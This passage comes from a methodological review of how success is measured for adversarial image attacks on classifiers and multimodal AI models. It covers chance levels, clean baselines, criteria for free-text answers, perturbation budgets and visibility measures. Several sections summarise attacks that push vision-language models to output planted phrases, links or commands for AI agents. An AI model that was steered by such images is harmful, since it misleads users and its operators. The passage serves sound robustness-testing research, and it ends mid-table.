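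Testing how much the success rate depends on the wording of the descriptions takes little compute. The image embeddings do not change with the wording, so a tester can save them once, score them against several sets of descriptions, and measure the spread in success rates.

### Chance level and the X-Transfer results

A classifier that gives the same answer to every picture is still right about one picture in ten if there are ten equally common classes. If an attack reduces a victim to that state, the relative drop is

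1 − 1 / (k × a)

where k is the number of classes and a is the clean accuracy. With ten classes and 90% clean accuracy, this comes to 89%. With a thousand classes and 70% clean accuracy, it comes to 99.9%. An attack tailored to each image can do better by pushing every picture away from its own correct label. A universal perturbation, which adds the same change to every picture, tends to push them all in a similar direction and has more trouble getting past this level.

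The effect appears in Huang and colleagues' results. The table gives averages over their nine victim encoders. They computed a perturbation on ImageNet pictures with the largest surrogate pool and added it to every picture in eight datasets. The patch in the fourth column is a visible pattern that covers part of the picture, with no limit on how much it changes the pixels there. The last column uses separate perturbations, each computed to make the victim choose a particular text.

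| Dataset | Classes | Relative drop, ε = 12/255 | Relative drop, visible patch | Targeted rate, ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.6% | 88.6% | 100.0% |
| STL10 | 10 | 57.1% | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 43 | 89.4% | 93.7% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 97.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 80.1% | 98.9% | 79.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 64.6% | 99.3% | 54.5% |
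| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 65.0% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 63.4% | 99.9% | 57.2% |

The more classes a dataset has, the higher the figure for the patch, from just under 90% to almost 100%. This would happen if the patch wiped out nearly all useful information on every dataset and only the chance level differed. Different chance levels probably also explain the ten-point gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the third column, so the gap is not evidence that CIFAR-100 is easier to attack.

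Chance cannot explain the gap between CIFAR-10 and STL10. Both have ten classes, nine of them shared, yet the relative drop is 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.1% on STL10. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, while STL10 pictures are 96, so when a tester enlarges both to the encoder's input size, the CIFAR-10 pictures have much less detail to compete with the perturbation. This may also be why the drop is larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Longer class lists make untargeted success easier for a fixed set of pictures, but this rule does not predict which of two datasets will have the higher success rate.

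The average over the eight datasets is 75.6%, but it depends heavily on which datasets are included. Without the two CIFAR datasets, it would be 69.9%.

The targeted rates need a different reading because Huang and colleagues added the attacker's text to the victim's list as an extra class and counted a success when the victim chose it. They averaged the results over ten such texts. The added text is not the correct label for any picture, so a victim that always chose it would be wrong every time, and the rate could reach 100%. This helps explain why a targeted rate can be higher than an untargeted one on the same dataset, as it is on CIFAR-10. On STL10 the difference is too large for this explanation alone, so the targeted perturbation must also have been more effective. On both datasets the victim had only ten other classes to choose from, compared with a thousand on ImageNet.

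### Targeted success and the clean control

Xu and colleagues took the attacker's class from the victim's own list. They also computed universal perturbations, but used one CLIP encoder as the surrogate and tested them on 85 trained classifiers. Their abstract gives the best results among the victims, with success rates of up to 85% on ImageNet and over 99% on CIFAR-10. The average was 96.5% on CIFAR-10, while the averages for seven families of ImageNet classifiers ranged from 40.8% to 85.1%.

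The attacker's target class was "hen" for ImageNet and "ship" for CIFAR-10. ImageNet has several classes similar to "hen", including rooster and partridge, and the victim models often ranked one of these first. On the Swin family, the victims ranked "hen" first for 40.8% of pictures but in the top five for 99.7%. Similar classes make untargeted success easier and targeted success harder. CIFAR-10 has nine classes besides "ship", and only a few of them, such as airplane, are at all similar to it.

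These figures do not show that UnivIntruder is stronger than X-Transfer, whose targeted rate on ImageNet was 57.2%. Xu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32/255 instead of 12/255, and attacked trained classifiers instead of zero-shot ones. When they lowered the limit to 16/255, the CIFAR-10 average fell from 96.3% to 71.1%.

They also report results for individual victims, so the measures can be compared on real data. One ImageNet classifier had 71.1% accuracy on clean pictures and 5.8% on perturbed ones, and it labelled 79.1% of the perturbed pictures as hens. Its error rate on perturbed pictures was therefore 94.2%, and its accuracy fell by 65.3 points, a relative drop of 91.8%. The flip rate is between 91.8% and 100%, depending on how many of the remaining correct answers were accidental corrections.

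The same classifier labelled 0.2% of the clean pictures as hens. Every targeted rate needs this control, because a victim may assign the attacker's class to some pictures without any attack. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the clean rate was 0.7% or 0.8%. It would have been about 10% if the test had included CIFAR-10's pictures of ships, so Xu and colleagues must have left them out. Including pictures of the target class inflates the success rate, because correct labels are counted as successful attacks.

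Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used the control with a more careful choice of classes. They picked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each from a different class, and randomly assigned the attacker's classes so that each was used exactly once and no picture was assigned its own class. They plotted the targeted rate next to the rate at which each victim gave the unperturbed pictures those same classes. With this design, a victim that labels every picture "hen" scores one success in a thousand, rather than the 100% it would score if "hen" were the attacker's class for every picture.

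A clean control would expose a victim that always answers "hen", but not one that does so only when a picture is badly disturbed. Rotating the classes guards against both. Xu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with five other classes and got averages between 90.1% and 98.5%, so their result does not come from a single default answer.

One of the models attacked in the 2021 study was a zero-shot CLIP classifier. Attacks computed on an ordinary ImageNet classifier made it predict the attacker's chosen class between 0.1% and 0.4% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.1%, so the weakest of these attacks did no better than chance. The best attack succeeded 26.7% of the time, using a surrogate that Springer and colleagues chose because it had been trained to resist small perturbations.

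The control matters more when a paper counts any appearance of the attacker's class in the victim's top five as a success, since that can easily happen by chance when the class resembles the picture. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) therefore also reports the success rate over only the pictures whose clean version did not have the attacker's class in the top five.

### Clean-correct images and stricter protocols

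A tester can avoid most of the arithmetic about initial errors by using only pictures that every model classifies correctly before the attack. On such a set, the error rate, accuracy drop, relative drop and flip rate are all equal. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, used 500 such pictures. They argue that the usual test, an untargeted attack at 16/255, is still too lenient because a perturbation that large may cause errors in many models simply by damaging the picture's content. They therefore also ran attacks with a smaller budget and with a targeted goal.

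The table shows average success rates on three trained ImageNet classifiers. A fourth, ResNet-50, was the surrogate. PGD is a standard basic attack. OPS, which transforms the picture while computing the perturbation, was the strongest of the seven attacks in every row.

| Goal | Budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
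| Targeted | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

All four rows use clean-correct pictures, so the fall from 71.9% comes entirely from the budget and the goal. Failures on the surrogate don't explain the fall for OPS, which succeeded there at least 95% of the time in every row. The targeted results are harder to interpret for some of the weaker attacks. AWT, for example, reached the chosen class on only 13.6% of pictures on its own surrogate at 16/255, so there was little to transfer.

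The drop does not prove that damage to the picture explains the higher figure, because a smaller budget weakens every attack, including one that exploits a real similarity between models. PGD fooled the victims only 6.2% of the time with the same 16/255 budget, so a change of that size does not ruin a picture by itself. When Wang and colleagues switched PGD's surrogate to a classifier trained to resist attacks, its average rose to 78.5% with the budget unchanged. A more direct control is to add random noise of the same size and count the errors it causes. Wang and colleagues recommend the untargeted test at 4/255 as the main protocol and consider the targeted test at that budget too strict to be useful for most attacks.

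### What clean-correct images leave out

Restricting a test to pictures that every model classifies correctly can discard most of them. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, found that only 38% of ImageNet's validation pictures passed this filter for seven classifiers. The weakest models largely determine which pictures remain, and the seven included AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which make many more mistakes than modern classifiers. Adding one poor model to a comparison can therefore change the attack success rates measured on all the others.

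The excluded pictures are the ambiguous, cluttered or unusual ones. A good classifier is right about many of them by only a small margin, so an attack would probably succeed more often on them than on the rest. A deployed classifier has to handle these pictures too, so a clean-correct success rate probably understates how often the attack would make a correct answer wrong in deployment.

Pictures that pass the filter still vary in how easily their predicted labels change. When Ozbulak and colleagues applied non-adversarial noise and contrast changes of up to 38/255, more than twice the usual perturbation limit, about half of the pictures changed label on at least one of the seven classifiers. Adversarial images made from this half transferred far more often than those made from the other half. Transfer success also differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between random draws of 1,000 pictures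 from the filtered set.

For a single victim, the better denominator is the number of pictures it classifies correctly, including those that other models misclassify. The subset that every model classifies correctly is useful for comparing victims, as long as the paper reports how many pictures were excluded and which models misclassified them. For a targeted attack, the tester should remove only the pictures that the victim already gives the target label. An attacker who wants a picture labelled "hen" has no reason to care whether the victim's original label was correct, so pictures that were initially misclassified as something other than "hen" should be kept.

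## Deciding what counts as success in a free-text answer

When a multimodal model answers in free text, the tester has no label to compare the answer with and must use the attacker's goal to decide which answers count as a success.

### A ladder of success

Suppose the source image shows a dog running on a beach and the target image shows a red sports car outside a hotel at night. The attacker also wants the answer to contain the address www.example.com. For the unaltered image, the victim model outputs "A dog running along a beach". The table lists invented answers to the adversarial image, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain.

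| Rung | Invented answer | Attacker's goal it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Changed wording | "A dog runs on the sand beside the sea." | None, because the answer is still right |
| Vague or confused description | "A blurry, abstract mix of colours and textures." | Making a captioning or search service useless for this picture |
| Wrong main object | "A horse standing in a field." | Hiding what the picture shows, for example from a content filter |
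| Target's general theme | "Traffic on a busy city street." | Moving the picture into another category, such as motoring |
| Target's main object | "A car parked on a street." | Passing one thing off as another |
| Target's details | "A red sports car outside a hotel at night." | Faking a particular record, such as a sales listing |
| Exact phrase | "A red sports car outside a hotel. Visit www.example.com." | Planting a link, or a command for an AI agent |

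The second and third criteria in the table are forms of untargeted success, and the four below them are forms of targeted success. The order isn't strict, because an answer could describe the dog correctly and then add the web address, which would meet the hardest criterion with almost no disruption. Someone planting a link might prefer that answer because it gives the user less reason to be suspicious.

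Before seeing any answers, the tester should choose the lowest standard of success that gives the attacker what they want. The choice has a large effect on the measured success rate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They had a language model rate how closely GPT-4o's captions of 1,000 adversarial images matched its captions of the targets. At a threshold of 0.3, which their scale describes as the same general theme, 86.8% of the attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 61.4% at 0.5 (the same main subject), 23.4% at 0.8 (closely related descriptions), and 5.6% at 0.9. The paper's headline rates of over 90% use the 0.3 threshold on a smaller set of 100 images.

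### Disturbed answers and delivered phrases

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, applied both the loosest and the strictest criteria for success to the same answers. They chose seven phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number", and seven pictures (three photographs and four documents or screenshots). For each phrase, they computed an image that pushed a group of two, three or four open multimodal models towards saying it. A separate pretrained network then converted that image into a faint pattern, within a budget of 16/255, which they added to the seven pictures. They asked the models ordinary questions such as "Describe this image" and compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to the altered picture.

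A simple text comparison classed 66.4% of the answers as disturbed, meaning that their similarity to the clean answer was below 0.85. A language-model judge, which looked at meaning, found a substantial or complete change in 46.6%. The same judge found some trace of the attacker's chosen content in only 50 pairs, or 0.756%:

- 31 contained a fragment of the theme, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the phrase was about a stolen election.
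- 17 contained something of the same kind as the phrase, such as "account number" for "card number".
- 2, or 0.030%, contained the phrase verbatim or nearly so. The answer that Liu and Lao quote has the web address but not the word "visit".

Disruption was 88 times as common as any trace of the chosen content by the text comparison, and 62 times as common by the judge's measure of disruption.

Some gap between untargeted and targeted success is inevitable, as with class labels, because few of the possible changed answers contain a given phrase. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) similarly reports that, when computing adversarial images, the untargeted version of its attack levelled off after about 20 to 30 steps, sooner than the targeted version, because it only had to move the answer away from the original.

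The text comparison also counts rewording, the mildest change on the scale. It classed every answer from Qwen2-VL-2B as disturbed, while the judge found a substantial change in 56.2% of them.

Liu and Lao think the second network preserves the general content of the first image but loses the exact words. One answer, for example, contained info@xyzlogistics.com instead of the chosen support@fakecorp.com. This explanation is plausible, since the network receives only a CLIP embedding of the first image, and CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions rather than to preserve exact text.

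They also suggest that a phrase is more likely to succeed on a picture that already contains similar text. That fits the two near-verbatim cases, which both came from one screenshot of computer code, but the weaker traces don't follow the pattern. The counts come to 29 traces in 3,780 pairs for documents and screenshots (0.77%) and 21 in 2,835 for photographs (0.74%).

### What limits the VisInject result

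The totals conceal large differences between the four models.

| Model | Pairs | Disturbed (text comparison) | Disturbed (judge) | Any trace of chosen content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.907% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.952% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000% |
| All except BLIP-2 | 4,410 | 99.5% | 70.0% | 1.134% |

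In Liu and Lao's appendix, BLIP-2 repeated the question back whether the picture was clean or altered. This is a simpler explanation for its zeros than their suggestion that its design may filter out the perturbation. Because BLIP-2 never described the clean picture, its answers can't show whether an attack changes its description. The last row, which leaves BLIP-2 out, is therefore the better summary.

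The disruption rate of 99.5% may be so high because any noise of that size would have changed the wording. Liu and Lao report no test with random noise, so it is unknown how much of the disruption is due to the attack.

Their check on the judge is also weaker than it sounds, because the "human labeller" they describe was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. In a sample of 110 pairs, the judge missed four of the nine partial or weak traces that Claude found. These misses hardly affect the main contrast, because doubling the number of traces would only raise the overall rate to about 1.5%.

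The more serious limits are on how far the results apply to other attacks. The experiment used seven pictures and four small models, and its two near-verbatim successes are one case that occurred twice. The second network may have erased phrases that a different attack would have delivered. Every model was also a surrogate for the images it was tested on, so the rates do not measure transfer. The only test on a non-surrogate model was one image uploaded to GPT-4o, which mentioned distortions and read the code correctly.

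The experiment is good evidence that changing an answer and choosing its content are separate events. Targeted attacks often succeed when they aim for a looser match than an exact phrase, so the experiment does not show that they generally fail. Jia and colleagues' 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash was a targeted rate, for matching the main subject of the target image. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports targeted rates for M-Attack of 34% on GPT-5-mini and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. The average similarity to the target on Gemini 3 Flash was only 0.17, which is too low for 42% of the answers to have scored 0.5 or more, so some of those successes must be matches of theme rather than of main object.

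The targeted rate also depends on the victim model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), it stayed around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget but exceeded 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets.

### Targeted and untargeted rates for MPCAttack

Li, Xu and colleagues report both targeted and untargeted success for MPCAttack. A targeted attack succeeds if the similarity between the victim's caption and a description of the target is above 0.5, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the caption's similarity to a description of the source is below 0.5. Each row of the table shows averages over four victims. Flickr30K is a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions.

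| Test images | Victims | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Open | 63.33% | 92.10% |
| ImageNet | Commercial | 63.38% | 90.55% |
| Flickr30K | Open | 29.54% | 63.99% |
| Flickr30K | Commercial | 19.09% | 54.89% |

On Flickr30K with open victims, untargeted success was about twice as common as targeted success. This gap is far smaller than in VisInject, most likely because the targeted criterion requires the target's main subject instead of a particular phrase. The paper's description of the scoring suggests that both rates come from the same adversarial images. If so, at least 34% of the captions mentioned neither the source's subject nor the target's. Those captions would be successes for an attacker trying to hide something, but not for one trying to plant a false description.

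An untargeted success rate needs a clean baseline, as the results for the commercial model Claude 3.5 show. On ImageNet pictures, a weak earlier attack called CoA had a targeted rate of 0.1% on both Claude 3.5 and GPT-5, but its untargeted rate was 36.1% on Claude 3.5 and 5.1% on GPT-5. The noise may have disturbed Claude 3.5 more, or Claude 3.5 may pick out different details each time it captions a picture, in which case two captions of the same clean picture would also often score below 0.5.

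Li, Xu and colleagues don't report a success rate for clean images, which would show how much of the 36.1% is background. MPCAttack's untargeted success rate on Claude 3.5 was 66.7%, so if all of the 36.1% were background, the attack would have added only about 31 points.

The Flickr30K results have a related problem because the judge compared the victim's caption with captions written by people, whereas the ImageNet test used the victim's own captions. The victim can accurately describe a clean photograph but mention different things than those people did, and this may count as a success under the untargeted criterion. The lower rates on Flickr30K therefore don't show how much harder its pictures are to attack.

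### Yes/no questions and open questions

The question asked of the victim model also affects the success rate. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures with two questions. The closed question was "Is this image a photo of {true label}? Yes or No?", and "No" counted as a success. The open question was "What is the main object in this image?", and the attack succeeded if a judge decided that the answer did not identify the true label or a synonym. The results below are for PIA-Mix, their strongest attack before they combined it with other techniques.

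| Victim | Closed question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 | 59% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 67% |
| Average | 66.0% | 75.0% |

Liang and colleagues added the open question in case the attacks worked only with yes/no questions. They call it the more challenging setting, but on average it gave the higher success rate. One plausible reason is that the closed question contains the right answer, so an uncertain victim model may simply answer yes. Another is that ImageNet's labels are very specific. If the victim calls a husky "a dog", the judge may mark the label as not identified, and this could happen on the clean picture too.

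Neither explanation accounts for Qwen2-VL, where the closed question gave the higher rate for all ten attacks compared. Qwen2-VL may answer "No" more readily than the other two models. The rate of "No" answers on clean pictures would help test this, but Liang and colleagues give no clean baseline for either question. The choice of question also changes how the victim models compare. Qwen2-VL looks 30 points more vulnerable than Claude 3.5 with the closed question and equally vulnerable with the open one.

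Yes/no questions can also make targeted success look easier than untargeted success. Li, Xu and colleagues used MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about pictures, and kept only the questions whose correct answer was yes. MPCAttack's success rate on GPT-4o was 63.42% for targeted attacks and 48.88% for untargeted ones.

If the source and target images both contain a person, even a perfect attack would leave the answer to "Is there a person in this image?" at "yes" and fail the untargeted test. A victim model that always outputs "yes" would pass every targeted test in which "yes" counts as success. A tester who uses closed questions should therefore choose ones with different correct answers for the source and the target, and also ask them about the clean source image.

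*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) asks several questions about each adversarial image, with the pass criteria fixed in advance. Depending on which answers pass, it classes the result as source retention, partial replacement or complete replacement. Only complete replacement counts towards its strict success rate. This is more informative than a single yes or no, because a caption that mixes the two images gets its own category.

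### Vague answers and refusals

Many attacks produce an answer that is neither right nor what the attacker wanted. Li, Zhao and colleagues counted how many failed targeted attacks from three earlier methods produced answers with vague descriptions, such as "blurry" or "abstract".

| Victim | Vague after AttackVLM | Vague after AnyAttack | Vague after SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 13% | 21% |
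| Claude 3.5 | 11% | 13% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 45% | 76% | 75% |

AttackVLM's targeted success rate on Gemini 2.0 never exceeded 2% in the same paper, so nearly all its attempts on that model failed. If the table describes a similar set of attempts, counting vague answers as untargeted successes would add about 45 percentage points to AttackVLM's rate on Gemini 2.0 and about 6 on GPT-4o. A tester who decided whether to count vague answers after reading them could make Gemini 2.0 look either much weaker than GPT-4o or about the same.

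Refusals need their own category because whether they count as success depends on the attacker's goal. A refusal is a success for someone who wants to stop a service from describing a picture, but a failure for someone who wants a false caption, and it might also alert the service's operator. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier test of Google's Bard chatbot in which SSA-CWA had a 22% success rate and a separate 5% rejection rate. Adding the two rates would measure success for the first attacker, but readers can only do this if the paper reports them separately.

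The following rules cover most of the difficult cases:

- A vague answer that no longer identifies the main object counts as disruption, but not as targeted success.
- An answer that identifies the main object and also mentions noise or distortion does not count as disruption.
- An answer that mentions both the source's object and the target's goes into a separate "mixed" category. The tester decides in advance whether it also counts as targeted success.
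- Refusals and unreadable answers stay in the denominator, and the tester reports each separately.

Other rules would be defensible, especially for answers that are partly right and partly wrong. A false object in an otherwise accurate caption is enough to mislead a shopper, but it does not hide the real object from a filter.

### Reporting disruption and targeted success

A tester should report both a disruption rate and a targeted success rate for the same adversarial images. Disruption means that the answer no longer identifies the main content of the original image, so an answer that describes the same content in different words doesn't count. Targeted success means that the answer matches the target at least as closely as the level the tester chose beforehand.

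Both rates need a baseline from unperturbed images. For targeted success, as with labels, the tester checks whether the victim's answer to each clean source image matches the target, using the same criterion used for the adversarial images.

To measure disruption, the tester scores both the clean answer and the adversarial answer against an independent description of the source image, such as a human caption. If the reference is instead the victim's own clean answer, the tester has to ask about the clean image a second time to get a baseline. Some models give identical answers when randomness is turned off, which would make their baseline zero. A further control with random noise of the same size as the perturbation avoids this.

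With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Measure | Adversarial images | Clean images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 64% | 8% | 11% |
| Targeted success (main object) | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Refusals | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Here, noise of the same size accounts for little of the disruption, and chance accounts for almost none of the targeted success. If noise alone had caused 60% disruption, the 64% disruption rate would be very weak evidence that the attack worked, but the 30% targeted success rate would still be strong evidence.

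## Setting the perturbation budget and checking whether people can see the change

An attack's success rate depends on how far the attacker may alter the picture. Many papers set one perturbation budget, usually 16/255, and treat any image within it as inconspicuous. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* that they followed this custom and left a better treatment of visibility to future work. A larger budget makes an attack more likely to succeed but also easier to see, so a tester needs to measure both.

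### What the budget allows

The usual limit lets a pixel's red, green and blue values each change by up to 16, about 6% of their range. A grey pixel with all three values at 128 can therefore become 144, 112 and 144, which is faintly purple.

The last column of the table gives the lowest possible peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels (dB). PSNR is a standard measure of image damage, and a higher value means less damage.

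| Budget | Share of the range | A value of 128 can become | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 124 to 132 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 120 to 136 | 30.1 dB |
| 12/255 | 4.7% | 116 to 140 | 26.5 dB |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 112 to 144 | 24.0 dB |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | 96 to 160 | 18.0 dB |

The budget limits only the largest change anywhere in the picture. Two other quantities describe the change as a whole. For a picture with n pixel values,

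mean change = (1/n) × Σ |δⱼ|

root-mean-square (RMS) change = √( (1/n) × Σ δⱼ² )

Squaring gives large changes more weight. Suppose one perturbation moves a quarter of the values by 16 steps and leaves the rest alone, while another moves every value by 8 steps. The first has a maximum of 16, a mean of 4 and an RMS of 8. For the second, all three are 8. PSNR depends only on the RMS change:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMS)

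The two perturbations therefore have the same PSNR, although only the second stays within a budget of 8/255.

The RMS change can never exceed the maximum. At 16/255, the worst case is a picture in which every value moves by the full 16 steps, and its PSNR is

20 × log₁₀(255 / 16) = 20 × 1.202 ≈ 24 dB

Halving the budget raises the minimum PSNR by 6 dB. For comparison, lossy compression of ordinary photographs typically gives a PSNR between 30 and 50 dB. A budget of 16/255 allows more distortion than that, although most attacks don't use the full budget.

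### How success depends on the budget

Li and colleagues ran M-Attack at three budgets on 100 images. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for O-Attack, a newer attack that uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates. Shahgir and colleagues ran PRAF-Attack at two budgets on 1,000 image pairs. All rates below are targeted success rates. The M-Attack rows use a similarity threshold of 0.3, and the other two rows use 0.5.

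| Attack and victims | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | – | 95% |
| M-Attack on Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | – | 78% |
| M-Attack on Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | – | 29% |
| O-Attack, average of six commercial models | – | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| PRAF-Attack, average of six open models | – | 22.5% | – | 61.6% |

The M-Attack results from 2025 show how much a comparison between victim models can depend on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the attack succeeded 16 times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude 3.5, but at 16/255 it succeeded only about three times as often. Both models now have newer successors.

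O-Attack's results on newer models show a similar effect. At 8/255, Kimi K2.5 looked the hardest of the six models to attack, with a success rate of 25% compared with 40% to 59% for the others. At 12/255, its rate was 67%, in the middle of the group. O-Attack also needs a much smaller perturbation budget than its predecessor, M-Attack, which averaged only 12.2% on the same six models at 8/255.

Extra computation did little to make up for a smaller budget. Doubling PRAF-Attack's optimisation steps from 300 to 600 raised its success rate at a budget of 8/255 from 22.5% to 25.0%.

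A tester also has to compute new images for each budget, because weakening a larger perturbation removes most of its effect. SPARK, the network that Shahgir and colleagues trained to produce starting perturbations, succeeded 53.4% of the time on its own at 16/255. Halving its finished perturbations to fit 8/255 cut the rate to 2.6%. The best of three ways of adapting the 16/255 version reached 5.3%, while a version trained for 8/255 reached 22.1%. Relying on the adapted perturbations would therefore have understated the success rate at the smaller budget at least fourfold.

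### Fewer images at the smaller budgets

O-Attack's main test used 1,000 image pairs, but Nie and colleagues do not state how many they used at 8/255 and 12/255. They probably used 100, because all 60 success rates they report for individual victim models at these budgets (five attacks on six models at each budget) are whole percentages. With 1,000 pairs, only about one rate in ten would be a whole percentage by chance. At 16/255, one of the 30 rates is a whole percentage.

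In the same results, MPCAttack's success rate on Grok fell from 69.0% at 12/255 to 66.3% at 16/255. Every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so raising the budget shouldn't make an attack weaker. A smaller or different set of images could easily produce a fall of this size.

The 81.4% average at 16/255 therefore probably comes from ten times as many images as the 47.7% at 8/255 and the 67.3% at 12/255. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, attacks did about ten points better on a set of 100 pairs than on the full 1,000. If the small set was also easier here, success rises more steeply with the budget than the three averages suggest. The increase from 8/255 to 16/255 is too large to be explained by the difference in samples, but the 14-point increase from 12/255 to 16/255 could be quite inaccurate.

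### Why the same budget can look different

Attacks use different amounts of the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues report the mean and RMS changes for several attacks with a nominal limit of 16/255. The table converts these changes to steps out of 255 and adds the PSNR calculated from the RMS change.

| Attack | Mean change | RMS change | Implied PSNR | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
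| M-Attack | 7.7 | 9.2 | 28.9 dB | 95% |
| AttackVLM (surrogate ViT-B/32) | 9.2 | 10.5 | 27.7 dB | 2% |
| AnyAttack | 12.2 | 13.3 | 25.7 dB | 42% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 15.3 | 24.4 dB | 9% |

SSA-CWA changes almost every pixel value by the maximum allowed, while M-Attack's RMS change is less than 60% of that maximum. M-Attack was still the most successful, so a larger overall change does not mean a stronger attack.

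A fifth attack in the comparison, AdvDiffVLM, had a mean change of 16.3 steps and an RMS change of 24.2. Neither is possible under a limit of 16, so AdvDiffVLM must have exceeded the budget. It still succeeded only 2% of the time on GPT-4o, so the larger changes did not make it look effective. Readers can catch such a breach only if the paper reports the mean and RMS changes.

The pattern of the changes matters as well as their size. Li and colleagues describe rough shapes in the images from SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, and an easily noticed, template-like disturbance in AnyAttack's. When amplified, O-Attack's perturbations contain outlines of objects from the target image, which Nie and colleagues see as a sign that the attack captures the target's meaning instead of quirks of the surrogates. But if a person can make out a faint sheep over a picture of a motorboat, a model that mentions sheep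 has given a partly correct description.

Some of the victim models' answers mention both images. For a toy fire engine altered towards a picture of geese, Gemini 3.1 described a surreal composite with a duck superimposed on a toy-like structure. This is a good reason to check whether people can see the duck too, though it doesn't prove that they would.

Whether people can see the change also depends on the original picture. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixel values may differ by only a step or two, so speckle of 16 steps stands out. In gravel or foliage, where neighbouring values already differ by much more, the same speckle can be invisible, even though PSNR is the same in both cases.

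The size at which people view an image also affects whether they can see the change. Li and colleagues resized their images to 224 × 224 pixels. If someone enlarges such an image to fill a screen, the speckle grows into visible blotches. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, fine speckle of the same strength partly averages out when the viewer's software shrinks the picture to fit.

### Perceptual measures

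Perceptual measures are meant to predict how a picture looks to people. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is one of the most widely used. It passes the original and altered pictures through a trained image network and compares the network's internal activations. Its developers calibrated it on people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures was closer to an original. A score of zero means no difference, and higher scores mean larger differences.

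There is no agreed LPIPS score at which a change becomes visible. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, an adversarial pattern might also shift the score in ways that don't match what people see.

NIQE (natural image quality evaluator) scores a picture without using the original. It measures how far the picture's statistics depart from those of natural photographs, and lower scores are better. This is closer to the situation of someone who receives an altered picture and has nothing to compare it with.

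Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, used nine image-quality measures, including these two and PSNR, to compare untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. They computed adversarial versions of 1,000 images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, then averaged the success rate over ResNet-50 and seven other models. The table shows some of their results at 16/255.

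| Attack | Success | PSNR | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 dB | 0.155 | 8.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.9 dB | 0.289 | 13.1 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 26.9 dB | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 26.6 dB | 0.262 | 7.9 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 28.1 dB | 0.214 | 7.1 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 26.2 dB | 0.293 | 6.8 |

MDCSMEF succeeded almost twice as often as MI-FGSM and still scored better on all three measures of image quality. But the measures can rank attacks differently. OPS has nearly the worst LPIPS score in the table and the best NIQE score, so a tester who published only one of them could make OPS look either conspicuous or natural.

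### Comparing attacks at equal success or equal visibility

PGD appears to be the stealthiest attack at 16/255, where it has the best LPIPS score, but it also failed about two-thirds of the time. An earlier benchmark of 23 attacks used the same budget and found that almost all the representative transfer attacks were more visible than PGD. Dai and colleagues argue that success and stealth appear to conflict because the budget is held fixed. A stronger attack can match PGD's success rate with a smaller budget, so a fair comparison would measure its visibility at that smaller budget.

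The researchers ran each attack at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted its success rate against each measure of visibility. Readers can compare how visible the attacks are at a given success rate, or how often they succeed at a given level of visibility. At PGD's success rate of 32%, the stronger attacks needed much smaller budgets than PGD and were less visible on the measures shown.

A second comparison used a different surrogate, ViT-B/16. The table shows five attacks, each at the budget where it succeeded about 63% of the time.

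| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
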